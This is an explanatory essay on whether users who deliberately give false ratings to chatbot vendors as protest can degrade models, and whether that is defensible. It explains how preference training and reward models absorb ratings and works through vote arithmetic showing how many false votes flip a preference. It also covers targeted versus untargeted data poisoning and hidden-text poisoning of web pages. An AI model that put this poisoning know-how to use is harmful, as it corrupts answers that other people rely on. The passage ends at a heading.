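# Deliberately false feedback to AI companies as protest: does it work, and is it defensible?

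## How user feedback reaches a commercial AI model

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, invite users to give feedback on the answers. A user can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose the better of two answers, or write a comment. The companies use some of this feedback to build the next version of a model. Some people who object to commercial AI therefore propose giving false ratings to make the next version worse.

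Someone who resents a vendor, perhaps because it trained its model on their writing without asking, might keep using the chatbot, mark every good answer as bad, and urge others on a forum to do the same. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) lists repeated negative feedback on high-quality answers among the ways to corrupt a model's training. Does this tactic make the model worse or lead the vendor to change course? And is it defensible to mislead the vendor about a model that other people rely on?

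It is hard to establish how many people deliberately give false feedback. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed or discussed a concrete action against AI. The largest groups of posts concerned software that detects AI-written text and software that alters pictures so that image models learn the wrong things from them. The researchers' classification has no category for false ratings. This is weak evidence that the tactic is rare, because the search looked mainly for the names of known tools and missed most actions that name none, and a thumbs-down requires no tool. Press coverage also focuses on other tactics. For example, the campaigners in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* work with web text and images.

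### How a vendor trains a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining. The company gathers a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting how a text will continue. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model after pretraining. It first fine-tunes the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This later stage is generally called preference training.

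OpenAI's scores reflect several things, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings bear most directly on the last of these, so a false rating is weighed against signals that ordinary users do not supply.

### Reward models and the preference formula

People cannot score every answer that a model writes during training. The vendor instead trains a second model, a reward model, to predict how good people would find an answer, and lets its scores guide the training of the chatbot. The raw material is usually a large set of comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards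 of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above the other. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for the chatbot characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

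Suppose that 100 honest users compare two answers and 75 prefer A. The reward gap that fits these votes is the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.10. If 20 protesters then vote for B, although they think A is better, A's share falls to 75 votes out of 120, or 62.5 per cent. The gap shrinks to 0.51, so the reward model still favours A, but less strongly. With 50 protesters the vote is tied and the gap is zero. With 51, training would push the chatbot towards the worse answer. In practice, hardly any two users rate the same pair. A reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones, so a false vote also affects answers that the protester never saw, and honest votes on those answers counteract it.

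A thumbs-down rates a single answer rather than comparing it with another. A vendor can train a reward model on such ratings to predict whether a user will press the button. The model gives the answer one score, and the same logistic function turns that score into a probability.

### Where a rating can go

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta gives an unusually full account of a reward model trained on feedback from ordinary users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a message, though only about 0.1 per cent of messages get one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent, and trained a model to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They then combined this model's score with two others, for helpfulness and safety, which were based on the work of expert annotators. With weights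 of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.3 for hearts, the resulting chatbot received 28 per cent more hearts in a live test, but scored 16 per cent lower on helpfulness. It also began saying goodbye too early, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation.

So a sparse signal from users can visibly change a model when the vendor gives it enough weight. But this design would have weakened the protest in the opening case. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, so a hostile user who withheld hearts would have been indistinguishable from the 99.9 per cent of messages that had none. False hearts on bad answers would have had far more influence, because the team had increased the share of hearts about a hundredfold. OpenAI lets users rate answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. It added a reward signal based on these ratings to an April 2025 update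 of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days.

Some training methods skip the reward model and use ratings directly as training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these methods. Direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of answers, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation needs only a like or dislike for each answer. In its experiments, false votes from a single ordinary user changed what a model stated as fact. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, also trains on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that turns those responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and can release a new version every five hours.

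Companies also use ratings to evaluate models. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. Han and colleagues recommend a related check with their reward model, whose predictions closely tracked the actual change in heart reactions across ten versions (a correlation of 0.95). False ratings in such a test don't change the model's weights and could at most influence the decision to release it. Indiscriminate ones are poorly suited even to that, because if the company assigns users to the old and new versions at random, people who mark everything as bad lower both scores about equally.

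A company may also leave a rating unused. Nie and colleagues write that they had too much daily traffic to train on all of it. They built predictors for five user signals, dropped three, including the thumbs-down, and kept those for whether a user gives a thumbs-up and whether the user continues the conversation. Even these only helped to rank candidate answers for a training set, while trained annotators supplied the main reward. The team had found that users often skip the thumbs-up on a useful clarifying question and give it to a flattering farewell. A protester outside the company cannot know about such choices. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, tell users only that they may train on feedback.

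### Four routes into a system

Users can affect what a chatbot tells people through four routes: ratings, stored conversations, public web pages that enter training data, and web pages that the chatbot looks up while answering.

Users who submit ratings have little control over content. Hillel and colleagues stress that their attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model always writes the answer. Any effect lasts as long as the model version that learned from the rating, or longer if the vendor reuses the data. Meta's characters went through eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month, and the team rebuilt one of its training sets from recent traffic each time. By contrast, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives a storage period of up to five years for rated conversations.

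Stored conversations give users more room for false feedback, because users write half of the text. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and even if they have opted out, rating a response can allow training on the whole conversation. A complaint can also affect training without a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that compares the probability the model gives to each piece of its answer before and after it has seen the user's next message. If a user objects to a long answer because they asked for a yes or a no, the pieces of that answer become less probable, and training discourages them. False complaints could affect training in the same way. How long their effect lasts again depends on how long the vendor keeps the data and the models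 trained on it.

Honest user feedback contains useful information that sabotage could spoil. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models revised faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's comments. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the comments and 70 per cent without them, and the smaller model did so in 53 per cent with them and 26 per cent without. An AI judge scored the revisions and agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations, but tests with errors that the researchers had planted showed the same pattern.

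The owner of a public website decides what its pages contain, but the builders of a training dataset decide which pages to crawl, which to filter out and which duplicates to drop. Protesters have used public web content too. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported that when the programming forum Stack Exchange let AI companies train on its posts, one user suggested that people edit their old answers to be "subtly wrong". Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from anti-AI tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and one such page in FineWeb, a ready-made dataset for pretraining. Deleting the original page would not remove it from copies of FineWeb.

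Retrieval means looking up web pages while answering, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone who can post on a site the chatbot consults can try to influence its answers, though moderators may remove the post and the search system may not pick the page. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* describes how sellers of peptides and hormone treatments covertly flooded a Reddit community on biohacking with posts, hoping chatbots would repeat them, and how the moderators eventually banned discussion of peptides. Such an effect can begin as soon as the search system finds the page, and it ends when the page disappears or the system stops choosing it.

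### False feedback and data poisoning

False feedback deliberately misreports the user's judgement of an answer in order to damage or steer the model. An honest complaint does not qualify, even if it is angry or mistaken. Sincere praise for a bad answer does not qualify either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) documents a user who responded favourably when the model gave answers that its safety training should have prevented. Training on that praise could do harm, but nothing suggests that the user was lying. The case is harder when someone gives every answer a thumbs-down because they believe that no machine-written answer deserves approval. This user is honest, because they are reporting a real judgement, though not the one the vendor wanted. But the vendor cannot distinguish them from the saboteur in the opening case by ratings alone, because both leave the same clicks.

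Protest differs in motive from pranks, commercial manipulation and state propaganda, which use similar methods. A prankster wants a laugh and may not intend to affect any model. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites the best-known example, a Reddit joke about eating glue that Google's AI search repeated as if it were serious in 2024. Commercial manipulators such as the peptide sellers want chatbots to recommend their products, and a state that plants propaganda wants people to believe a political claim. Both need the public to keep trusting chatbots, whereas a protester who hopes to make a model useless wants people to lose that trust.

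Data poisoning means putting misleading material into the data a model learns from, so that the model gets worse or changes in a chosen way. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, applies the term to both pretraining and fine-tuning. False feedback is therefore a form of data poisoning when the vendor trains on it. When the vendor only counts it in a test, it instead misleads the people who decide on a release. Planting pages for retrieval falls outside the definition because the model doesn't learn from them.

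*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which degrades a system's performance in general, from targeted poisoning, which changes its behaviour on particular inputs and leaves the rest intact. Protesters who mark every good answer as bad are attempting the first kind, while a group that rewards only answers repeating one false claim about the vendor is attempting the second. The voting example above suggests that targeted poisoning could be much easier in practice. To make a model worse at everything, protesters have to outweigh honest users on every subject. A group planting a single claim has to outweigh them only where that claim comes up, and few other people may be rating those answers.

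## The case for sabotage: unpaid work and the power to disrupt

The best defence of false feedback is based on the idea that people who rate answers are workers. It combines recent writing on unpaid online labour with the labour movement's much older defence of deliberately bad work.

1. Rating and correcting a chatbot's answers is work, and the vendor makes money from it.
2. The vendor does not pay for this work.
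3. A single user has no power to negotiate the terms.
4. People who do unpaid or badly paid work, on terms they cannot negotiate, may lower its quality.
5. Users may therefore give false feedback.

Statements 1 to 3 describe a grievance, and statement 4 adds that the grievance makes sabotage permissible. Someone could fully share the grievance and still reject statement 4. Many protesters would add that AI companies trained on their words without properly asking them, but the argument does not depend on that.

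### Is a click work?

Theorists called online activity labour long before users could rate chatbots. Tiziana Terranova's *Free Labor* (2003; first published in 2000) included building websites, writing to mailing lists and hosting chats. By her account, more than 30,000 volunteers in 1996 were helping the internet provider America Online (AOL) bring in at least $7 million a month. In early 1999, when about 15,000 remained, seven of them asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages.

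In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, the economists Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that companies usually treat user data as capital, something they created themselves by observing willing people. The economists object that this ignores users' part in producing the data, weakens their incentive to contribute and spreads the gains unequally. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) count rating as "data labor", along with liking, clicking and posting. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute defines such labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation".

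That definition covers almost everything people do online. Someone who types a search, reads the results and closes the window produces a useful record without meaning to do anything for anyone. If that counts as labour, calling an activity labour no longer shows that the person doing it deserves a wage.

Ratings have a better claim to being work than most clicks do, because Meta also gives trained annotators the job of judging chatbot answers. Written corrections have an even stronger claim, since they helped models repair faulty answers in an experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. But annotators judge what the vendor gives them, by the vendor's standards, while users rate when they feel like it. And a rating earns the vendor money only if the vendor uses it. Meta's chatbot characters did not learn from the thumbs-down, so a user who pressed it conscientiously for months contributed nothing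 to their training. Statement 1 is therefore true of some feedback, but users cannot tell which feedback that is.

Rating can be work even though it is optional, since volunteers in a charity shop also work. Its being optional bears more on whether raters have a complaint. Terranova herself wrote that free labour is not necessarily exploited, since members of early online communities gave their time willingly for the pleasure of talking to each other. But she also thought that people could enjoy an activity while a company exploited it.

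Another argument for calling ratings labour is that the people who give them have little bargaining power. A job applicant usually needs the wage more than a large employer needs that applicant, which is partly why labour law supports unions and collective bargaining. Chatbot users are in a similar position, because the vendor writes the terms and loses almost nothing when one person leaves. On this view, it hardly matters how little effort a click takes. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody needs to rate answers the way most people need a wage to live.

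### Free access as payment

Vendors can answer the complaint about pay by pointing out that most users get the chatbot for free. In the Brookings commentary *Should we treat data as labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues asked whether free services in return for data are the best arrangement possible.

The reply that free access compensates users is weak for ratings, because a user who never rates an answer gets the same free chatbot as one who rates every answer. At most, access compensates users for their conversations, which the vendor may also train on. If users never had to rate answers to get access, though, the vendor made no bargain about ratings that it could have broken, which weakens the protester's case.

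Unpaid writers have heard a similar reply. After AOL bought the Huffington Post in 2011, bloggers who had written for the news site without pay began a boycott and a lawsuit. *In Search of the Lost Paycheck* (Ross, 2016) recalls that defenders of the "attention economy" pointed to the exposure that freelancers received. The boycott had little practical effect, though the dispute did win a public hearing for arguments about fair pay. Exposure at least went to the individual writer, whereas raters get a better next model, which also goes to people who never rated anything.

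Paying subscribers have a stronger grievance than free users. They already pay for access, so a vendor that trains on their ratings cannot claim that access compensates them for that work. But they have less excuse for sabotage, because they can cut the vendor's revenue at once by cancelling, without misleading anyone. A free user who leaves, by contrast, may even save the vendor the cost of answering.

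### One rating and a hundred million

Can a vendor exploit people whose individual contributions are worth almost nothing? An illustrative sum, with invented figures, helps here. Vincent and colleagues note that many studies have found diminishing returns from additional training data. So suppose that every doubling of the number of ratings is worth another $1 million to a vendor. Then n ratings are worth

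V(n) = $1 million × log₂(n)

With 100 million ratings, the total is about $26.6 million, or an average of 26.6 cents per rating. Withdrawing one rating, however, would cost the vendor only about 1.4 cents. Someone who gives 50 ratings a year could ask for $13.30 as an equal share of the total, and the vendor could truthfully answer that losing those ratings would cost it only 72 cents.

If the vendor paid everyone at the lower rate, it would hand out about $1.4 million and keep $25 million. So the tiny value of each rating doesn't show that the vendor treats the group fairly. A shop that overcharges a million customers by ten cents each has still wrongly taken $100,000. But the $25 million doesn't prove exploitation either. Ratings are useless without the model, the computers and the engineers, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide what they produce together. Noema's *Data As Labor*,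 which favours people bargaining collectively over their data, lists how to return the collective value to individuals as an unresolved issue.

How much users are owed also affects how far they may go in protest. If AOL's 30,000 volunteers had together brought in the whole $7 million a month, each would have accounted for about $233 a month, enough to look like a part-time wage. The rater in the example could claim $13.30 a year, which is a weak justification for spoiling a product that other people use. Defenders of sabotage have a stronger argument if they object to who sets the terms rather than to the missing money.

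### Bad pay, bad work

The idea that underpaid people may work badly has a long history in the labour movement. Émile Pouget summed it up as "for bad pay, bad work" in *Sabotage*, an almanac article of 1898, and explained it to French workers by quoting a British dockers' manifesto. Employers said that labour was merchandise, so the dockers argued that it should be sold like other merchandise. Someone who offers four francs for a five-franc hat gets a worse hat, and someone who offers ten francs for six shirts at two francs each gets five shirts.

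In a later book, also called *Sabotage*, Pouget added that a true contract requires two parties who are equal and free to refuse, and that a worker who needs bread is neither when facing an employer. In his view, the two sign only a truce on the stronger side's terms, so a worker who secretly works badly is not being disloyal. Defenders of false feedback can make a similar argument about terms of use that a user must accept in full or not at all.

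Pouget's book also describes successes. Around 1881, the operators at the central telegraph office in Paris petitioned for ten francs for a night shift instead of five. They got no answer and could not strike. One morning all the lines were dead, and for days the engineers could not find out why. The administration then granted the ten francs, and the next day the lines worked again. In 1889, dockers in Glasgow lost a strike after they were replaced by inexperienced farm hands, whose work the employers praised. The dockers' union secretary told them to go back and work as clumsily as the farm hands had, and the employers soon offered the pay rise they had refused.

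Elizabeth Gurley Flynn also tells the dockers' story in *Sabotage* (1917), a pamphlet for the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a radical American union. The employers gave in after a few days in Pouget's version and after a few months in Flynn's. Both were campaigners retelling a story that suited them, so their accounts are better evidence of what the movement believed than of how well the tactic works.

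Flynn defined sabotage as "the withdrawal of efficiency", in the quantity of work, its quality or the service that goes with it. By this definition, a user who stops rating reduces the quantity, and one who rates falsely lowers the quality. Flynn called the slowdown "an unfair day's work for an unfair day's wage". But she declined to justify sabotage on moral grounds, writing that workers' need for it was excuse enough. Her pamphlet offered no justification to anyone who thought employers and workers could settle their differences amicably. Pouget likewise held that workers and employers had separate moralities and that the end justified the means. A defender of false feedback who wants to persuade people outside that class struggle can borrow little from these writers beyond the rule of bad work for bad pay.

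Sabotage was controversial even within the labour movement. The French union confederation endorsed it in 1897, but at the 1900 congress 76 delegates voted against it, with 117 in favour. The socialist leader Jean Jaurès told the French parliament in 1907 that sabotage was repugnant to workers' pride in their skill. The Socialist Party of America adopted a rule against members who advocated it in 1912, according to the publishers' note to an English edition of Pouget's *Sabotage* (1912). The IWW later withdrew Flynn's pamphlet *Sabotage* from its official literature, according to the union's page on the pamphlet, and now takes no position on the practice.

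Flynn answered two of the objections. Some critics feared for workers' moral character, and she replied that someone who makes one small part of a shoe all day has no pride in the product to lose. Others called sabotage cowardly, and she replied that saboteurs risk their jobs to benefit others. Her first answer applies fairly well to chatbot users, since few people take pride in the ratings they give, but the second applies poorly because someone who presses a button at home risks very little.

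### From the workshop to the thumbs-down

Taken strictly, the rule about bad pay does not cover false feedback. A hatter who isn't paid may keep his hats, but that doesn't entitle him to deliver one that hurts the buyer. By the same reasoning, an unpaid rater may stop rating or rate carelessly. A false rating goes further, because it pushes a reward model in the wrong direction and leaves the vendor worse off than no rating would. Anyone defending false ratings needs the more radical claim that workers may coerce an employer who holds all the power.

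The movement did defend actively spoiling goods. Flynn wrote her pamphlet partly to support Frederic Sumner Boyd, who had been convicted in New Jersey after advising silk dyers to use chemicals that would make the silk impossible to weave. Pouget describes fur cutters in Philadelphia who shrank the patterns by about a third of an inch before going on strike, so that none of the coats their replacements made would fit.

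Yet the French unions' 1897 resolution recommended boycott and sabotage only where a strike was not enough, and Pouget stressed cases in which workers could not strike at all. Users can stop rating whenever they like and lose nothing by it. A defender of false feedback must therefore argue that stopping is too weak. The invented figures above lend this some support, since withholding half of the 100 million ratings would cost the vendor only $1 million of the $26.6 million.

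Sabotage used for bargaining also requires a demand. The telegraph operators had petitioned first, and the service recovered as soon as they got what they wanted. A lone user who marks good answers as bad does not tell the vendor what would make them stop. They also cannot restore the service as the operators did, because they cannot make a model unlearn their ratings. A group that announces its terms is closer to the historical examples, but it also alerts the vendor.

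Pouget also insisted that sabotage may hurt the employer but never the consumer. He wrote that when newspapers reported that bakers had put ground glass in bread, union members strenuously denied it and called such an act criminal. Flynn was less strict. She approved of kitchen workers who oversalted the soup during a dispute with New York hotels, and argued that diners were better off with inedible soup than with dirty soup they could eat. But a diner notices too much salt at the first spoonful and sends the soup back, while someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may not notice that the answer has become slightly worse. Successful false feedback hurts the vendor only by worsening the answers other people receive, so it is hard to defend under Pouget's rule.

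Both writers also praised what they called "open mouth" sabotage, which consists of telling the truth. For example, a waiter tells a customer that the lobster salad is old, or a shop assistant reveals how the shop cheats on weight. The closest equivalent for a chatbot user would be to publish the model's errors or to rate its bad answers honestly and harshly.

### Payment or disruption

If vendors owe raters something, the natural remedy is to pay them. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues look to competition, regulation and a data labour movement to bring that about. The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, whose proposals Vincent and colleagues summarise, called for data unions to negotiate with technology companies on their members' behalf. Such a union could win its members a share of the $25 million in the example, which none of them could win alone.

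Sabotage could still have a place in such a plan. Flynn argued that employers give way to power and ignore appeals to sympathy or justice, and a data union that couldn't hurt the vendor could only make appeals. Vincent and colleagues list poisoning as one of the ways the public could exert pressure, along with data strikes, in which people withhold or delete their data. A union might threaten false ratings until the vendor agreed to negotiate, then call them off. This is the most coherent version of the argument because it includes a demand and a stopping point, which an isolated saboteur lacks.

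But the argument from unpaid work fits badly with someone who objects to commercial AI as such. That person would not stop giving false feedback for $13.30 a year, and probably not for any sum. So unpaid rating is not their real complaint, and they need an argument that does not depend on wages.

### Resistance by people subject to AI

The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, are a better precedent for such a protester. Historians describe their attacks as selective, although their name now stands for a blind hatred of technology. According to Monash Lens' *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too*, they attacked particular machines because they understood how owners were using them to worsen working conditions. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called the practice "collective bargaining by riot". Machines were only one of the workers' troubles, since war had closed export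 markets and food was expensive. Later historians have questioned how far the riots formed a single class movement.

The parallel with the Luddites is closest for writers and illustrators who fear that AI will take their income. It is weaker for false ratings as a method, because the Luddites could choose which workshops' machines to break. People who mark every good answer as bad are trying to damage everything the model does, including uses they don't object to.

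Agnew, McKee and colleagues make a general case for subversion in *Technologies of Resistance to AI* (2023). They work at Google DeepMind, which itself builds AI models. They argue that AI should be "resistible", meaning that the people AI systems affect, above all marginalised groups, should be able to change or destroy datasets and models that companies built without their consent, and should not have to ask the owners first. They draw on the political scientist James Scott's "weapons of the weak", the small acts by which powerless people obstruct powerful ones. One of Scott's examples is a wooden beam laid across a road to keep labour-saving farm machines out of the fields.

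Agnew and colleagues propose four tests for a tool of resistance. It should work without the consent of those who benefit from the harm, require only knowledge and resources that the affected people already have, act quickly enough to stop the harm, and carry little burden or risk. False feedback does well on the second test, since anyone can press a button. It does less well on the first because, although the vendor doesn't have to approve of the protest, it decides whether to train on the ratings and can defeat the protest without knowing about it. Speed depends on how often the vendor releases a new version of its model. The protest places little burden on the protester but may place more on bystanders, and Pouget's rule about consumers applies to them here as well.

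The paper also gives more weight to adapting technology to local needs than to smashing it. Its examples of resistance include Native Americans who remade imported cloth to strengthen their own culture. Speakers of a minority language who kept giving honest low ratings to answers that misrepresented their customs would be resisting the vendor's choices in much the way that Agnew and colleagues describe, without giving any false feedback.

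## The case against: consent, honesty and the terms of use

Opponents of false feedback can welcome sincere harsh ratings. They object to lying in an exchange that the user entered freely and can leave at any time.

The protester chose the chatbot and accepted the vendor's terms, and nobody has to rate an answer. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the sentence "You have no obligation to give us Feedback", and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) leave users free to stop using the service at any time. Someone who resents the vendor can therefore avoid lying by rating honestly, ignoring the buttons or closing the account. Lying is usually excused when a person is cornered, as when soldiers ask a householder whether anyone is hiding upstairs and silence would reveal the answer. Chatbot users are not in that position, because they can ignore the rating buttons without revealing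 anything, even if the vendor has wronged them.

### What the vendors tell users

How much users have agreed to depends on what the companies tell them. The main documents are OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's consumer terms and its *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. In late 2026 the rules for personal accounts were these:

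| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts | On unless the user opts out | On while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| How to stop it | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Turn off training in the privacy settings, or use an incognito chat | Turn off "Keep activity", or use a temporary chat |
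| What feedback releases after opting out | The whole conversation | The whole conversation | The last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files |
| Storage | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions; no separate period for ratings | Up to 5 years for chats if the user allows training; 5 years for rated conversations | 18 months for saved chats unless the user changes it; up to 3 years for feedback that staff have reviewed |

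Google's notice does not state whether "Keep activity" is on by default. But in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers, including Google, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Business customers get better terms. OpenAI, for example, does not train on their conversations unless they opt in.

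The third row matters most for a protester, because a hostile thumbs-down can give the vendor a conversation it would otherwise have left alone. The conversation is also hard to withdraw. Anthropic separates ratings from user IDs before using them, which protects privacy but presumably makes a rating hard to find on request. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have seen, even if the user deletes them.

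A protester who gives false feedback may be breaking a promise made by accepting the terms of use. OpenAI forbids users to "interfere with or disrupt" its services, and Anthropic's terms have a similar clause. Both companies' examples are technical: viruses, floods of traffic and getting round usage limits. Google's general terms of May 2024 also banned interference and listed fake reviews among the deceptive uses. OpenAI and Anthropic require accurate information when someone opens an account, but they don't set this condition for feedback. OpenAI's *Service terms*, which add rules for particular products, have no clause on ratings either.

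The argument from accepted terms is weaker than it looks. A false rating may break a general promise not to interfere, but users made no specific promise to rate sincerely. Opponents of false feedback can reply that honesty does not depend on contracts. A passer-by who deliberately sends a tourist the wrong way is dishonest, even though he never promised to give good directions.

### Consent by default

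Defenders of false feedback answer that clicking "accept" is barely consent. American privacy protection relies heavily on notice and consent, in which a company publishes its practices and people then decide whether to use the service. King and colleagues summarise two decades of criticism of this system. The policies are long, dense and full of legal language, people rarely read them, and reading them all would take hundreds of hours. OpenAI alone used at least six policies to govern what it did with chats.

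Experiments support the complaint. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 per cent missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

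Anthropic's 2025 policy change shows how much a default can affect consent. Until then, the company had trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. It then began training on them unless users opted out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, existing users saw a large black "Accept" button and a small training switch that was already on. In its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, and users did have to choose if they wanted to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025. They could also change their minds later. Still, anyone who pressed "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training, and to storage for up to five years instead of 30 days.

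Opting out can also mean losing features. Turning off "Keep activity" in Gemini disconnects it from some other services, including Google's office software. King and colleagues found that some developers offered no way to opt out. Under EU and UK data protection law, Google relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent when it uses most chats to improve its models. This legal ground lets a company process personal data without asking first, though people may have a right to object.

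All this is a good case against the vendors but a weak defence of the saboteur. The complaint about unread terms is that people do not know what they have agreed to. Anyone who gives false ratings to damage the next model knows that the vendor may train on ratings, because the plan depends on it. They cannot claim ignorance about how ratings are used, though they can still object that other users are ignorant, or that nobody could negotiate the terms.

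Opting out is not a complete remedy either. If a Claude user switches training off, Anthropic stops using old and new chats in future training, but the data stays in models already trained on it and in training runs under way. A user who discovers the default after a year cannot withdraw the chats already used, which is a reason for resentment and perhaps for compensation.

### Does missing consent license deception?

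Even if the defenders are right that the vendor never had valid consent, a right to deceive the vendor needs a further argument. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient, who may refuse further treatment, sue, and warn everyone else. That wrong does not by itself entitle the patient to falsify the hospital's records, especially if other patients' treatment depends on them. The surgeon lacked the patient's permission, and the direct way to withhold permission is to refuse.

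The most obvious justification for giving a company false information is self-defence. A shop may insist on a phone number before it will sell someone a shirt, and many people would see nothing wrong in making one up to avoid sales calls they never agreed to. Likewise, someone whose chatbot has no opt-out might give a false name, age or home town to keep the real ones from the vendor.

Calling a good answer bad does not hide anything about the user or stop the company from using their data. If the user has opted out, the rating even allows the company to use more of it. Self-defence therefore justifies some false statements that people make about themselves to a chatbot, but not false ratings of its answers.

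A defender might reply that the lie is meant to force the vendor to ask properly for consent next time. Like the argument from unpaid labour, this reply depends on the radical premise that people without power may coerce a company that has it. The lack of consent makes the grievance more serious, but it doesn't establish that premise.

### People who had no setting to change

Writers, artists and forum members whose public work went into training data are in a different position from users because they didn't choose the service, accept any terms or see an opt-out switch. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* has a short passage on personal data that the company obtains from third parties to train its models, and Anthropic publishes a separate privacy policy for people who do not use its products. Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on publicly accessible material.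 For people whose work was used this way, staying silent would have meant publishing nothing, often years before chatbots existed.

The law has given them little help, at least in the United States. California's privacy law, which King and colleagues call the broadest in the country, leaves out most information that is already public. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered three companies to delete personal data and the algorithms they trained on it, but by September 2025 it had not acted against any large developer of language models over privacy.

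*Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* describes a web author's response to learning that OpenAI had taken their writing. The author rejected robots.txt, a file that asks automated programs to stay away from a site, because companies had already ignored such requests. Blocking the programs' network addresses looked like an endless task. The author instead settled on hiding text in their own pages to waste the resources of any language model that processed them, and hoped enough people would do something similar to push companies towards asking permission first. The author expected safeguards against the trick, called it a drop in the bucket and felt some guilt about the energy it might waste.

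The self-defence argument fits this case much better. The author spoils a copy that someone takes without asking, the taker can avoid the damage by not taking it, and human readers never see the hidden text. (Human readers do see old forum answers that someone has edited to be subtly wrong.) But the argument covers only the author's own pages. If the same author opens a ChatGPT account and starts marking good answers as bad, they have now accepted terms of use, and they are misreporting the quality of ChatGPT's answers. The original wrong gives them a better motive than most protesters have, but false ratings don't protect their writing.

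### Is a thumbs-down a lie?

On the usual definition, to lie is to state something you believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Pressing a button may not state anything. It might be like booing at a theatre, where someone who boos a play they secretly enjoyed behaves badly but doesn't exactly lie. Or a rating might be more like a vote. People who vote for their second choice to keep out their third are not lying about their preferences, because everyone knows that voters do this. If a thumbs-down only means "train the model away from answers like this", a protester who presses it on a good answer is being sincere, because they do want the model trained that way.

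The context usually makes false feedback dishonest. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* refers to a "report issues" thumbs-down button and asks people to use it for answers they believe are inaccurate, biased or harmful. Pressing that button on a good answer is close to filing a false report. Deliberately choosing the worse of two answers is a clearer case when the vendor has asked which is better, because the click answers a question. A written comment that a date is wrong is plainly a lie if the protester knows the date is correct.

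A false rating may mislead somebody, although a reward model can't be deceived in the ordinary sense and perhaps no human ever looks at a given click. Google sends feedback to trained reviewers, and OpenAI's staff look at ratings when they decide whether to release a model. A false rating could give these people a false belief even if they see it only as part of an average.

Deception does not require a statement. Immanuel Kant, whose views on lying were unusually strict, gave his students the example of a man who packs his bags so that onlookers will think he is going on a journey. Kant did not count this as a lie, since the onlookers had no right to expect that the man's actions would reveal his plans. A defender of false feedback might say the same of a thumbs-down, but nobody asked the man about his plans, whereas the vendor has asked the user a question and the user is answering it through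 the channel provided.

### Is truth owed to an opponent?

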